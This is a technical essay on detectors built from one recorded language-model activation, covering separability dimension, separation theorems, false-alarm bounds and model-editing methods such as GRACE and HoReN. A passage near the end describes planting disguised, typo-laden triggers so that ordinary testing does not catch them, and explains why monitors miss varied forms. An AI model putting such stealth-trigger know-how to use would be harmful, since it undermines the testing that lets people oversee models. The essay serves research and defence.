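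Estimates of dimension can differ widely on the same data. One example is the curve with the 1,000 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, up to cos 500t, sin 500t, where t is drawn at random. The coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so a variance-based estimate is 1,000. With enough points, each point's nearest neighbours lie along the curve, so a nearest-neighbour estimate is 1. At α = 0.8, about one random pair in 1,400 fails to separate, compared with one in five on an ordinary circle. Neither estimate would be a useful guide to how often a detector fires on this curve.

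The estimators also disagree on standard test data. Albergante and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a 70-dimensional cube and added a little noise. Their separability-based estimate was 68.7, while TwoNN, a popular method that uses the two nearest neighbours, gave 39.2 and a variance-based method gave 43. For photographs of a sculpture with three degrees of freedom, the same three methods gave 3.1, 3.5 and 8. *Quasi-orthogonality and intrinsic dimensions as measures of learning and generalisation* (Zhou, Gorban and colleagues, 2022) applied several estimators to 64-coordinate features from untrained image networks. The networks that performed well after training mostly had separability-based estimates of 1 to 2 and TwoNN estimates of up to 8.

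Most published estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models come from nearest-neighbour methods. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the TwoNN estimate peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models with between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses 50,000 Wikipedia sequences of 100 words and models with more than 3,500 coordinates. Its estimates are always orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates. They peak in the middle layers and, in some models, again near the end.

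*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the methods behind these values underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The paper also proves that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Yet the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B rise in the early layers. The familiar hump in the estimates across layers must therefore reflect some property of the distances between activations other than the true dimension.

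The choice of text also affects the estimated dimension. Osman and colleagues estimated a much higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions when their sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. The order reversed when they compared 25 of each, with 400 occurrences per word. An estimate based on 128 neighbours describes the contexts of a single word if that word occurs more than 128 times, and the vocabulary as a whole if each word occurs 64 times or fewer. Neither kind of estimate measures how often a detector for one activation would fire on another.

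### The separability dimension

The failure rate of random pairs does show this, and one can express it as a dimension. Sutton and colleagues define the separability dimension of a distribution D as

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ),

where x and y are independent draws from D and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Here y plays the part of the stored activation and x that of a new input. At δ = 0, the event in the formula is a failure of the Fisher test at α = 1. For vectors of length 1, other thresholds correspond to δ = α − 1.

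The −1 makes the definition give exactly d for a uniform distribution on a d-dimensional unit ball. The points y that fail for a given x fill a ball of radius |x|/2, which takes up a fraction (|x|/2)^d of the volume. Since |x|^d is 1/2 on average, the failure probability is 2^−(d+1). For a uniform distribution on a sphere, n(D, 0) is infinite, because no two distinct points on a sphere fail at α = 1. If all the data are at a single point, the value is −1 for any negative δ.

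This dimension appears in bounds on false alarms because it is a failure rate on a logarithmic scale. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and a detector fires when an input's cosine with the stored vector is at least α. If it fires on a share q of random inputs, it fires on both of two independent inputs with probability q². Both inputs are then within a certain angle of the stored vector, so they are within twice that angle of each other, and their cosine is at least 2α² − 1. Two random inputs are this close with probability 2^(−(1+n(D, δ))), where δ = 2α² − 2. So q is at most 2^(−(1+n(D, δ))/2), which is the bound that Sutton and colleagues prove.

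As with the bound for strongly log-concave data, somebody can choose the stored item, and only the inputs have to be random draws from D. But this bound needs no assumption about the inputs' density. Dividing the exponent by 2 allows for the worst possible choice of item but weakens the bound.

Sutton and colleagues measured a separability dimension of 13.9 at layer 18 of GPT-J, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. The dimension rose to 16.7 when they subtracted the mean activation of general text before scaling the vectors to length 1. Their detectors use α = 0.995, for which δ is about −0.02. With these values, a dimension of 16.7 gives a bound of 0.22%, the figure they report for this layer, and a dimension of 13.9 would give 0.57%. In the models they studied, the dimension was highest about halfway through the layers.

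At δ = −0.02, a separability dimension of 16.7 for the recentred activations means that about one random pair in 213,000 has a cosine of 0.98 or more. Points spread uniformly over a sphere would come this close equally often in only about 7 dimensions, so it would be wrong to picture the activations as a uniform sphere in 16.7 dimensions. Albergante and colleagues make this kind of comparison directly, using a version of the sphere formula with √(2πn) in the denominator, which they found makes it usable in low dimensions. A separability dimension therefore means little without its threshold and reference shape. The sample size also limits what one can measure, because 20,000 prompts give about 200 million pairs, and a dimension much above 26 would leave no failures of separation to count.

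### Face embeddings as a test case

Gorban and colleagues studied separability in 13,233 photographs of 5,749 well-known people. They used FaceNet, a network trained to place photographs of the same person close together, to turn each photograph into 128 coordinates. They kept the 57 principal components whose variance was at least a tenth of the largest, whitened them and tested every image against every other.

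| Threshold α | Inseparable from some other image | Inseparable from another person's image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,058 (30.7%) | 55 (0.42%) |
| 0.9 | 751 (5.7%) | 13 (0.10%) |
| 0.95 | 123 (0.93%) | 6 (0.05%) |
| 0.98 | 26 (0.20%) | 5 (0.04%) |
| 0.99 | 10 (0.08%) | 5 (0.04%) |

Nearly all the failures at α = 0.8 are between photographs of the same person. Gorban and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a discriminant built from one photograph also recognises others of that person. These matches are false alarms, however, when the goal is to detect one particular photograph.

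Scaling the vectors to length 1 changed the counts only moderately, to 3,826 and 37 at α = 0.8. The failure rate over all images then matched that of uniform data on a sphere in about 16 dimensions at α = 0.8 and 14 at α = 0.9. When only images of other people counted, the values were about 27 and 19. The matching dimension would be the same at every threshold if the data were uniform. It falls here because very close pairs are more common than on a sphere, and they are the only pairs left at high thresholds. At α = 0.99, two pairs of identical images had different names because of labelling mistakes. After Gorban and colleagues corrected these, the curve still differed from that of any sphere, which they attribute to clusters.

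An average over pairs also does not show how unevenly the failures are distributed across images. At α = 0.8, before scaling to length 1, about one random pair in 11,000 failed, or 1.2 failures per image. If the failures were spread at random, about 30% of the images would have none. Instead, 69% had none, so the failures must be concentrated on a minority of images. The separability dimension therefore describes a typical item better than it describes any particular one, and anyone who wants to flag a specific record has to check that record.

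If we use the measured dimension as n in the central theorem, with n = 16, α = 0.8, r = 0.75 and a required probability of 99%, the theorem covers 0.01 × 1.2^16 points, or about 0.18, so it guarantees nothing. Covering one point would take 26 dimensions. With all 57 components as n, the theorem would cover 326 points.

Substituting the separability dimension for n in the theorem is only a heuristic, because n is the number of coordinates of a space in which the data have a density, whereas the separability dimension restates an observed failure rate. Nobody has fitted r or the constant C to the faces, and the clusters make r = 0.75 in 57 dimensions doubtful. Images can still be separable without the theorem's guarantee, as more than two thirds of them were from all 13,232 others at α = 0.8.

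### Low dimension and thin margins

Points can be separable even in very few dimensions. If 1,000 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a straight line just inside the circle can cut off any one of them from the other 999. But the detector's threshold must fall within a gap of about 0.00002, because the inner product of a point with itself is 1 and with either neighbour is 0.99998. At any lower threshold, the detector also fires on the neighbours. At α = 0.8, it fires on 204 of the other 999 points.

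For 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, the largest inner product between a given point and any other is typically about 0.3, which is 0.7 below the point's inner product with itself. This margin is wider than in the lower-dimensional case, but the points are separable in both.

This matters for language models because their normalisation layers put activations on a sphere, or on a stretched and shifted copy of one, before the next part of the model reads them. One common kind, RMSNorm, divides each vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. Another, LayerNorm, does the same after subtracting the average of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate. Both then rescale the coordinates with learned weights, and LayerNorm also adds a learned shift.

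On a sphere of radius 1, any two different vectors x and y satisfy (x, y) < 1 = (x, x). Some α below 1 therefore separates x from every other vector on a finite list, however long the list is. If none of the learned weights is zero, stretching and shifting map hyperplanes to hyperplanes, so a separating hyperplane still exists afterwards. A stored activation that differs from the others after normalisation can therefore always be separated from them, without a random draw, a density condition or a high dimension. Whether the margin is wide enough to be useful remains open, and depends partly on the dimension of the data.

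Normalisation can make whole groups separable too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns which attribute belongs to which subject. In this construction, true statements produce a shorter internal vector than false ones, but no hyperplane separates the two groups. Dividing each vector by its length makes its fixed parts larger for true statements, so a hyperplane can then separate the groups. Under symmetric weights, the margin is at least (1 − 1/√(1 + a² + b²))/(2√2), where a and b measure how strongly the model has learned its associations. This bound is 0.15 when both are 1 and 0.003 when both are 0.1. A probe on the second model would be correct on clean data but could fail after a slight disturbance.

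### Random variation in every direction

The best argument for applying the theory to clustered activations is a theorem by Gorban and colleagues that allows any kind of clustering. It starts with M arbitrary points in a ball of radius 1 − ε, and these may all lie in a plane or even coincide. Each point moves by its own random displacement, drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional ball of radius ε. The detector for a displaced point is centred on the point's original position and uses the displacement as its weight vector.

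For any t between 1/√n and 1, every displaced point is separable from all the others with probability at least

1 − (2M²/(t√n)) × (1 − t²)^((n+1)/2) − M(2t/ε)^n.

The proof works because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between the two is 1/64. Other points therefore extend very little in the direction of the displacement, while the displacement is almost always close to its maximum length ε. The formula's second term bounds the probability that some other vector extends further than t in that direction. The third bounds the probability that some displacement is shorter than 2t.

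With the best choice of t for each ε, the theorem covers the following numbers of points in 4,096 dimensions with 99% probability.

| Radius of the random displacement, ε | Points covered |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | about 4,800 |
| 0.3 | about 2 billion |
| 0.5 | about 10^27 |

The number of activations the theorem covers grows roughly as exp(nε²/16), so halving ε divides the exponent by four. The theorem covers more activations than anyone could record at ε = 0.5, but essentially none at ε = 0.1. The displacements also have to fill many dimensions. If they are confined to a k-dimensional subspace, k replaces n in the formula. A million points at ε = 0.5 then require about 1,000 dimensions, and with 20 dimensions the theorem guarantees nothing at any ε.

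The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how activations vary around the centre of their cluster. For occurrences of one word, this variation comes from context. If correct, the nearest-neighbour estimates of about 20 dimensions would rule out using the theorem, but such methods can miss the true value by a wide margin.

The GPT-J measurement gives some evidence about ε. Suppose two activations each consist of a centre of length at most 1 − ε and an independent random displacement of length ε. Their cosine can hardly exceed (1 − ε)²/((1 − ε)² + ε²), even if the centres coincide. This limit is 0.5 at ε = 0.5, and it reaches 0.98 only if ε is 0.125 or less. At a dimension of 16.7, about 940 of the 200 million pairs in a sample of 20,000 prompts would have a cosine of at least 0.98. In these pairs, the random displacements are either small or not independent. At ε = 0.125, the theorem covers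 about seven points. Some of the pairs may be trivial, since the prompts were as short as two tokens and several may have begun with the same words. Activations from the other prompts could still have much larger random displacements.

Independence is the more serious problem. In the theorem, each record gets its own random displacement, so even two identical records would move apart. A language model, however, computes essentially the same activation whenever it processes the same text, so the displacement depends on the context. Two unrelated documents that use the same word may well push its activation in unrelated directions, and for them the theorem could be a reasonable approximation. But two versions of a patient's record that differ in one digit give the word almost the same context, so they probably produce almost the same displacement.

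## A detector built from one recorded activation

Gorban and his co-authors developed the separation theorems for error correctors, which were already detectors of this kind. *One-trial correction of legacy AI systems and stochastic separation theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2019) applied them to a network trained to detect pedestrians in images. After the network makes a mistake, its owner records its internal state, and the corrector changes the output whenever that state recurs.

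The corrector was meant to use components the original system could also use, need little compute, generalise, learn without iterative training, and leave the system's behaviour on a large set of other inputs unchanged. It was taken as known that a weighted sum with a threshold meets the first three requirements, and the separation theorems were used to show that it meets the last two. The theorems therefore did not support the claim about generalisation even in this first application. Standard results on how linear classifiers generalise are about fitting many examples, so they give little reason to expect a classifier built from one example to generalise.

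The same paper shows that two hyperplanes can isolate a point even when one cannot. If the data are projected onto a plane where no other point coincides with the stored one, two lines that cross at a sharp enough angle can enclose the stored point and nothing else. This works for any finite set of distinct points in two or more dimensions, whatever their distribution. A detector's success on the list used to build it is therefore weak evidence that it works well, and only tests on new inputs are informative.

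### The detector and its guarantee

Sutton and colleagues ran such tests on language models. They wanted to correct a model's answer to one prompt without affecting its other answers, so each correction needed a detector that fires only on that prompt. They built the detector in four steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the activation at the last token in a chosen layer.
2. Undo the learned stretching and shifting of the layer's normalisation, which leaves a vector of length 1. For large sets of detectors, they instead subtract the mean activation of 500 Wikipedia passages and then scale to length 1.
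3. Store the result, x, as the weight vector.
4. Process each new input in the same way to get y, and fire when the inner product (x, y) exceeds 1 − θ.

Since (x, x) = 1, this is the Fisher detector with α = 1 − θ, but without whitening. Their main experiments use θ = 0.005, so α = 0.995. The detector then fires on a small cap of the sphere centred on x, which contains every point within 5.7 degrees of x, or equivalently within a straight-line distance of 0.1.

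Any two inputs in the same cap are at most 11.5 degrees apart, and random pairs are rarely that close. The detector's false positive rate is therefore at most 2^(−(1+n)/2), where n is the separability dimension, or about 0.2% for GPT-J. This bound halves with every two extra dimensions, so guaranteeing at most one false alarm per million inputs requires a dimension of about 39.

Demonstrating a dimension that high would take a lot of data. At n = 39, only about one random pair in a trillion is close enough to count, so a sample would need roughly 1.4 million prompts to contain one. The 20,000 prompts that Sutton and colleagues used cannot reliably guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 0.007%, or one in 14,000 inputs.

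The bound is pessimistic for most items because it must hold for the worst one. The worst case arises when all the close pairs come from one tight cluster of inputs, such as texts that end in the same boilerplate phrase, and the stored item is in the middle of it. If the stored item is instead drawn at random from the same distribution as the inputs, its expected false positive rate is the share of random pairs with a cosine above 0.995. For GPT-J that is at most one in 213,000, compared with one in 460 for the worst item.

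When only one particular item matters, testing its detector directly gives a stronger guarantee. If the detector does not fire on any of 20,000 independent inputs, its false positive rate on inputs of that kind is below 0.015% with 95% confidence. This is about 14 times stricter than the bound for GPT-J and requires no more data. The bound is more useful when the items to store are not yet known, because one measurement covers every possible choice.

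Sutton and colleagues also prove a version in which the stored prompt is random and the input is fixed. The probability that the input makes the detector fire is again at most 2^(−(1+n)/2), but n now describes the distribution from which the stored prompt is drawn. If that prompt is a hospital record filled in from a template, n is the value for records from that template, which could be much lower than the value for Wikipedia text.

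To separate the stored prompt from a known near-copy, the construction optionally replaces the weight vector x with x − c, where c is a chosen vector. The detector then fires when (y − x, x − c) + θ is at least 0, which tilts the hyperplane. Suppose a near-copy has a cosine of 0.997 with x, so the ordinary detector fires on it. With c equal to 0.9 times the near-copy's vector, the tilted detector narrowly rejects it. But the cap on which the detector fires grows from a radius of 5.7 degrees to 38 degrees, because the hyperplane cuts much deeper into the sphere. So a hyperplane can separate two nearly identical inputs and still be a poor detector for everything else. In this example, reducing θ to 0.002 would be safer. It also excludes the near-copy and shrinks the cap to 3.6 degrees, although the detector then tolerates even less variation in its own item.

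### What the detectors fired on

The experiments used two transformers, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and one state space model, Mamba 1.4B, which carries information along the text differently. The prompts came from two factual datasets. MultiCounterFact (MCF) contains short statements for the model to complete, such as "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is", and ZsRE contains questions.

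Sutton and colleagues stored only prompts to which the model's answer differed from the one in the dataset, whether or not the model's answer was false. For example, Llama continued "Louane, a native" with "of Normandy, France", where the dataset expected "French". They did not select prompts for being memorised or compare text from the training data with text from outside it. The same four steps would work on a sentence that was not in the training data. The results are therefore evidence about whether a detector avoids firing on other inputs, which is half of the generalisation claim, but not about attribution.

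The first experiment used 1,000 prompts from each dataset and tested one detector at a time, at various depths. The test inputs were all the other prompts in the same dataset and 20,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off after 2 to 100 tokens. In the middle and later layers of all three models, almost no other prompt in the dataset made a detector fire.

They then put 10,000 detectors for MCF prompts into one layer at once and tested them on the 10,877 MCF prompts that remained.

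| Model | Layer | False positive rate on other MCF prompts | Same rate as a number of prompts | False positive rate on Wikipedia text | Bound for one detector on MCF prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17 | 0.0008 | 9 | 0 | 0.0018 |
| GPT-J | 18 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0 | 0.0027 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 33 | 0.0006 | 6 or 7 | 0 | 0.0048 |

For the same experiment with 1,000 and 4,000 detectors, Sutton and colleagues count a prompt as a false positive if any detector in the set fires on it. They don't repeat this definition for the set of 10,000, but it is the natural reading. The rate for Llama then means that 9 of the 10,877 prompts made at least one detector fire, which is an excellent result for about 109 million detector-prompt pairs.

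If the rates were averages over single detectors, each Llama detector would fire on about 9 prompts, for a total of about 87,000 false alarms. The two readings differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The bound applies to one detector at a time, so the choice of reading also affects how the results compare with it. On the first reading, all 10,000 detectors together produced fewer false alarms than the bound allows for a single one. The theory does not guarantee this, because 10,000 bounds of 0.2% add up to more than 100%.

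Only about 19,500 passages were available for the Wikipedia test, so its zeros are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 0.015% for the whole set. The passages were also easy negatives, because they break off at random points, whereas an MCF prompt breaks off just before the answer, often after a word such as "is" or "was". Osman and colleagues found that activations tend to cluster by word, so few of these passages are likely to have had activations close to that of a stored prompt. The other MCF prompts are a harder test, although Sutton and colleagues describe even those as mostly unrelated to one another.

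The stored prompts provide another check, because Sutton and colleagues included only corrections that worked in isolation. Interference from the others must therefore explain any that failed once all 10,000 were present. This happened to 17 corrections in Llama and none in the other two models. Anyone with a set of detectors can look for such conflicts in advance by computing the inner product of every pair of stored vectors and checking for values above the threshold. For 10,000 items this is about 50 million inner products, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly.

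A third test used text from outside the domain of the stored prompts. Sutton and colleagues built 1,000 detectors from MCF prompts and ran them on Pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents from a large and varied training corpus. The mean false positive rate was 0 for Llama on 9,710 documents (8.1 million tokens) and 0 for GPT-J on 8,640 documents (4.6 million tokens). It was 0.000155 for Mamba on all 10,000 documents (12.8 million tokens).

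The paper reports the numbers of both documents and tokens, but not which of them is the denominator of the false-alarm rate. If one trial is one document, the average Mamba detector fired on between one and two of the 10,000 documents. If one trial is one token, it fired about 2,000 times, or once in every five documents on average. The variation between detectors is weak evidence that a trial is a document. The standard deviation of their rates is 0.000145, and chance would give about 0.000125 if each detector fired on 1.55 documents on average. If trials were tokens, chance alone would give a far smaller standard deviation, though detectors could also differ in how prone they are to false alarms.

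The distinction matters for monitoring a model in use. If an item could appear anywhere, a monitor has to check every token position, so a long document gives thousands of chances for a false alarm. One indirect result suggests that GPT-J does well even by this measure. Sutton and colleagues installed one correction in each of three copies of the model and computed how well each copy predicted the full Pile-10k documents, token by token. The scores matched the original model's to four decimal places. Frequent false alarms would probably have changed them, though a few among millions of tokens might not have.

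### Why depth and threshold matter

Detectors did worse in the early layers. The separability dimension was low there, so the guarantee was weak, and in Mamba many more of the detectors responded to one another's prompts. Sutton and colleagues establish the link between low dimension and poor selectivity but don't explain why the early layers have a low dimension.

A likely reason is that early activations depend mostly on the current token. At the first layer, the activation at the end of "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is" contains little beyond the word "is", so every other prompt ending in "is" produces nearly the same vector. Later layers add information from the preceding words, which moves these vectors apart. By the middle layers, an activation's nearest neighbours may still be other occurrences of the same word, but they can be more than 5.7 degrees away.

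The dimension falls somewhat after the middle of the model, possibly because the final layers prepare to predict the next token, which makes prompts with the same likely continuation more alike. For example, all prompts that ask for a person's native language call for the name of a language. Sutton and colleagues got their best results from the middle of the network and recommend using the measured dimension to choose the layer.

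The threshold θ has at least as large an effect. They compared θ = 0.005 with θ = 0.05, which corresponds to α = 0.95. With θ = 0.05, the guaranteed false positive rate on the two sets of factual prompts was about 10% or higher in most layers of most models. With θ = 0.005, it was close to zero in the middle and later layers, so they used that value in all their other experiments.

A tenfold increase in θ widens the angle only modestly, from 5.7 to 18.2 degrees. At θ = 0.05, two inputs that make the same detector fire can be up to 36 degrees apart. A guarantee of 10% therefore means that one random pair of prompts in 100 is within 36 degrees, which is plausible for short factual prompts with similar forms. The actual false positive rate of a typical detector at θ = 0.05 could still be far below 10%, since the bound covers the worst item. But the guarantee is no longer useful to anyone who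 needs a detector with that much tolerance.

Sutton and colleagues did not measure whether their detectors fire on reworded prompts, because they aimed to change the response to a single prompt. Researchers who edit models for other purposes usually want the edit to work on reworded prompts too, and their results show how much this reduces selectivity.

### Editing methods that match stored activations

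Model editing changes what a trained model outputs in particular cases, for instance to update an outdated fact. Some editing methods store activations and look them up whenever the model runs. Each stored activation acts as a single-item detector, so tests of these methods are also evidence about such detectors.

The best-known example is GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022). It keeps a list of entries, each with a stored activation (the key), a replacement value and a radius. When a new activation falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes that key's value. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. If a new edit is far from every existing key, it gets its own entry with a standard initial radius. If it is close to a key with the same desired answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If it is close to a key with a conflicting answer, GRACE shrinks that key's radius and adds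 a new entry.

On a sphere of radius 1, a point is within a distance ε of a key exactly when its inner product with the key is at least 1 − ε²/2. Sutton and colleagues therefore treat GRACE as a variant of their own detector in a less favourable coordinate system, without the centring that raised GPT-J's separability dimension. In their tests, the two methods had similar false positive rates, and GRACE's rule for enlarging radii was never triggered because the MCF prompts were too dissimilar. They expect GRACE's false positive rate to rise significantly with more closely related edits, and they cite the GRACE paper's own results, in which the model retained its original behaviour poorly after 1,000 edits. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) runs GRACE with cosine distance, which makes its matching rule equivalent to a threshold on the inner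 product of normalised vectors.

Sutton and colleagues also discuss Transformer-Patcher, which adds one artificial neuron per mistake to the model's last layer. It trains these neurons by gradient descent instead of computing them from a single activation. They show that their theory covers this method too, but their results suggest that the last layer is not the best place for the neurons.

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) tested GRACE on six language models with up to 10,000 edits from ZsRE. It reports two measures that correspond roughly to the two halves of the generalisation claim. "Locality" is the share of output tokens that stay the same on unrelated questions, and "generalization" is the share of output tokens that are correct when the question is reworded. GRACE's locality was 1.00 throughout, and its generalization was between 0.01 and 0.06. Its stored activations hardly ever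 interfered with unrelated questions, but they were nearly useless for recognising reworded versions of the edited questions.

The length of the vectors caused part of the problem. Fang and colleagues argue that length mostly reflects incidental features of the prompt, while direction reflects its meaning. With 1,000 edits in Llama 3.1 8B, scaling all vectors to length 1 raised generalization from 0.07 to 0.33, and locality stayed at 0.99 or above.

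The paper's own method, HoReN, adds a step before comparing a new activation with the keys. It moves the activation a tenth of the way towards a weighted average of all the keys, in which the nearest keys count most. A reworded question is usually much closer to one key than to the rest, so it moves towards that key, while an unrelated question is about equally far from all of them and gets little closer to any one. This step raised generalization to 0.93 in the same test.

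The extra step would add little to a detector that stores only one item. With a single key, the weighted average is the key itself, so every input moves towards it, whether related or not. At HoReN's threshold of 0.85, this is equivalent to lowering the threshold to about 0.82. The method's advantage therefore depends on having many other stored items to compare against.

HoReN also uses far lower thresholds than Sutton and colleagues do. Its thresholds are 0.80 to 0.85 for Llama models and 0.55 to 0.60 for Qwen models, which correspond to caps with radii of 32 to 57 degrees. They are not strictly comparable with Sutton and colleagues' thresholds, because HoReN averages activations over roughly the last 60% of the prompt and takes them from a different point within the layer. Even so, HoReN needs a separate threshold for each model family. This shows that a given cosine has no fixed meaning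 across models, so a threshold that is safe for one may be too loose for another.

*MEMOIR* (2025) reduces each stored activation to a sparse mask, a short list of selected coordinates, and measures how much the mask of a new prompt overlaps with it. If the overlap with every stored mask is below a threshold, the model runs without the edits. The method assumes that a reworded prompt has a mask similar to the original's and that an unrelated prompt doesn't.

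That expectation is hardest to meet for unrelated prompts that share words with a stored one. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, by Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, found that editors which match activations are highly prone to applying an edit to irrelevant prompts with overlapping words. This fits the finding that activations cluster by word and suggests that unrelated questions are too easy a test. GRACE also caused more disturbance in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), which made multiple edits to three code-writing models. Specificity, a measure of how well other behaviour survives, fell by 0.05, 0.08 and 0.19, where a fall of 1 is total collapse. GRACE was still among the few methods that did not collapse completely.

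Fang and colleagues measured the effect of similar prompts most directly. On ZsRE, where the test questions are unrelated to the edits, HoReN's locality in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.99 with 1,000 edits to 0.89 with 50,000. On WikiBigEdit, where the test questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts, locality with the same model and threshold was 0.68 after 500 edits and 0.63 after 3,000. This means that 32% to 37% of the output tokens changed on questions that the edits should not have affected. They attribute part of this to the less regular structure of the prompts, which makes the stored activations noisier.

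## Recognising the same item in new contexts

Even when the wording of a trigger or memorised passage is fixed, its activation changes with the preceding text. Each item therefore produces a cloud of activations, and a single recording is one point in that cloud.

In the canary "The random number is 281265017", the activation at the last digit depends on whether the sentence opens a document or follows three paragraphs of an email. An extra space or a typo can split the text into different tokens. The reading position also matters, because the activation at the last digit differs from the one at the full stop after it.

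### How far the activation moves

The cosine between an item's activations in two contexts means little without a baseline, because random pairs of activations can also have a high cosine. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.85 between random pairs of activations at mid-depth in five model families. In some layers of OPT and Qwen3, the average is at least 0.99. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last activations of different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 for a Pythia model.

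Centring removes this baseline. If unrelated activations have an average cosine of b and two occurrences of an item have a cosine of s, the cosine after centring is about (s − b)/(1 − b). A raw cosine of 0.9 then becomes 0.88 when b is 0.2, but only 0.5 when b is 0.8.

Spelling changes and context changes seem to affect different layers. *TokDrift* (2025) changed only the naming style or spacing in program code and compared activations at the last token of each changed sequence. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations was almost 0 at the input layer and higher in later layers. Some of that rise may be because all activations in those later layers are generally similar to one another.

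*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found the opposite pattern for context. It trained probes on words that the model saw in isolation, each split into several tokens, and tested them on other words in Wikipedia sentences. At one early layer the probes transferred almost perfectly, with a median AUC loss of 0.004 across 12 models and a maximum of 0.04. In deeper layers, where the activation takes in more of the preceding text, they did much worse than probes trained on running text. These were shared-direction probes, whereas a detector built from one recording has no other examples to average out the effects of context.

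It is hard to choose a layer for a single-item detector because activations vary least with context in the early layers, where detectors are least selective. In the middle layers, where Sutton and colleagues found the best selectivity, the preceding text has already changed the item's activation.

Reading the activation late in a long passage may help, because most of the nearby preceding text then belongs to the passage. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It measured the probability that models assigned to the correct continuation of a memorised sample when given its beginning, with or without a retrieved document in front. Adding a document changed which samples the models exposed, mostly among those close to the exposure threshold. Longer beginnings made both the probabilities and the set of exposed samples more stable. The study measured outputs, so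 it is a guess that activations would also be more stable.

Anyone who holds an item can measure the variation directly by inserting the item into a few hundred varied documents, recording the activation each time, centring the results and computing their cosines with the stored vector. The threshold has to be below most of those cosines.

### The price of a lower threshold

For unrelated inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the approximate formula used earlier slightly overestimates the false-match rate in low dimensions. The exact rate in n dimensions is half the regularised incomplete beta function with parameters (n − 1)/2 and 1/2, evaluated at 1 − α². At n = 16, the dimension that matched the face data at α = 0.8, the exact rates are as follows.

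| Threshold α | Angle | False-match rate per activation | 500-token documents with at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.0000004 | 0.02% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.00006 | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.0009 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.005 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.02 | almost all |

Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.5 multiplies false matches by about 355. Keeping the rate at 0.00006 with α = 0.5 would take about 53 dimensions. The last column assumes that the tokens in a document are independent. In real documents false matches would cluster, so they would affect fewer documents, with more false matches in each affected document.

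The results for faces also suggest that 0.02 may be too pessimistic for real data. The faces' matching dimension was higher at lower thresholds, and if that trend continued, the rate at 0.5 would be lower than in the table. Thresholds in this range are realistic, though, since Fang and colleagues needed values between 0.55 and 0.85 to recognise reworded questions.

### Typing errors and added sentences

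Sutton and colleagues tested this kind of variation from an attacker's point of view. An attacker doesn't want ordinary testing to set off a planted trigger, so the researchers disguised their triggers. For example, they changed "Can I have a free car please?" to "CanI have a frae car plraese?".

For the main typing-error test, they took 500 prompts from each of their two factual datasets, replaced random characters to imitate typos, and built a detector for one corrupted version of a prompt at α = 0.995. The detector seldom fired on other corruptions of the same prompt. In a further test with 300 prompts from each dataset, they left the prompt intact and put either an unrelated Wikipedia sentence of 7 to 25 tokens or a misspelt introductory phrase in front of it.

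This selectivity is excellent for the attacker, but it means poor recall for a monitor that should catch the item in every form, because the corrupted versions that failed to set off the detector are all forms of the item.

The experiments can't show exactly how poor this recognition is, because of how Sutton and colleagues selected the triggers. They rejected any corrupted prompt whose detector also fired on the clean original, and in the added-sentence test they rejected any trigger whose detector fired on the prompt or the sentence alone. The selection therefore guaranteed that the detector wouldn't fire on the clean prompt. It also removed the mildest corruptions, which had hardly moved the activations and which a detector would have recognised most easily.

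Their bound on false positives also limits recall. If every input is a corruption of the stored prompt, each firing is a hit, so recall is at most 2^(−(1+n)/2), where n is the separability dimension of the corruptions. With n = 9, the detector recognises at most about 3% of them. High dimension therefore helps only when it is in the unrelated text, not in the corruptions.

### Separating a whole cluster

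*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) extends the separation theorems from points to clusters. In the simplest version, each cluster fits inside a ball of radius R, and the detector uses the cluster's centre x as its weight vector. The cluster is separated from the others if (x, y′) is at most α(x, x′) for every member x′ of the cluster and every member y′ of the other clusters.

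As in the theorem for points, each other cluster rules out a ball of positions for x. Its radius is now at most

ξ = 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α).

The second term accounts for the size of both clusters. The theorem requires ξ to be below 1, because otherwise the excluded ball could be as large as the whole space. At α = 0.8, R must therefore be below 1/6. If the cluster's centre is at distance 1 from the overall mean, any two of its members then have a cosine of at least 0.94. At α = 0.5, the first term alone is 1, which leaves no room for variation.

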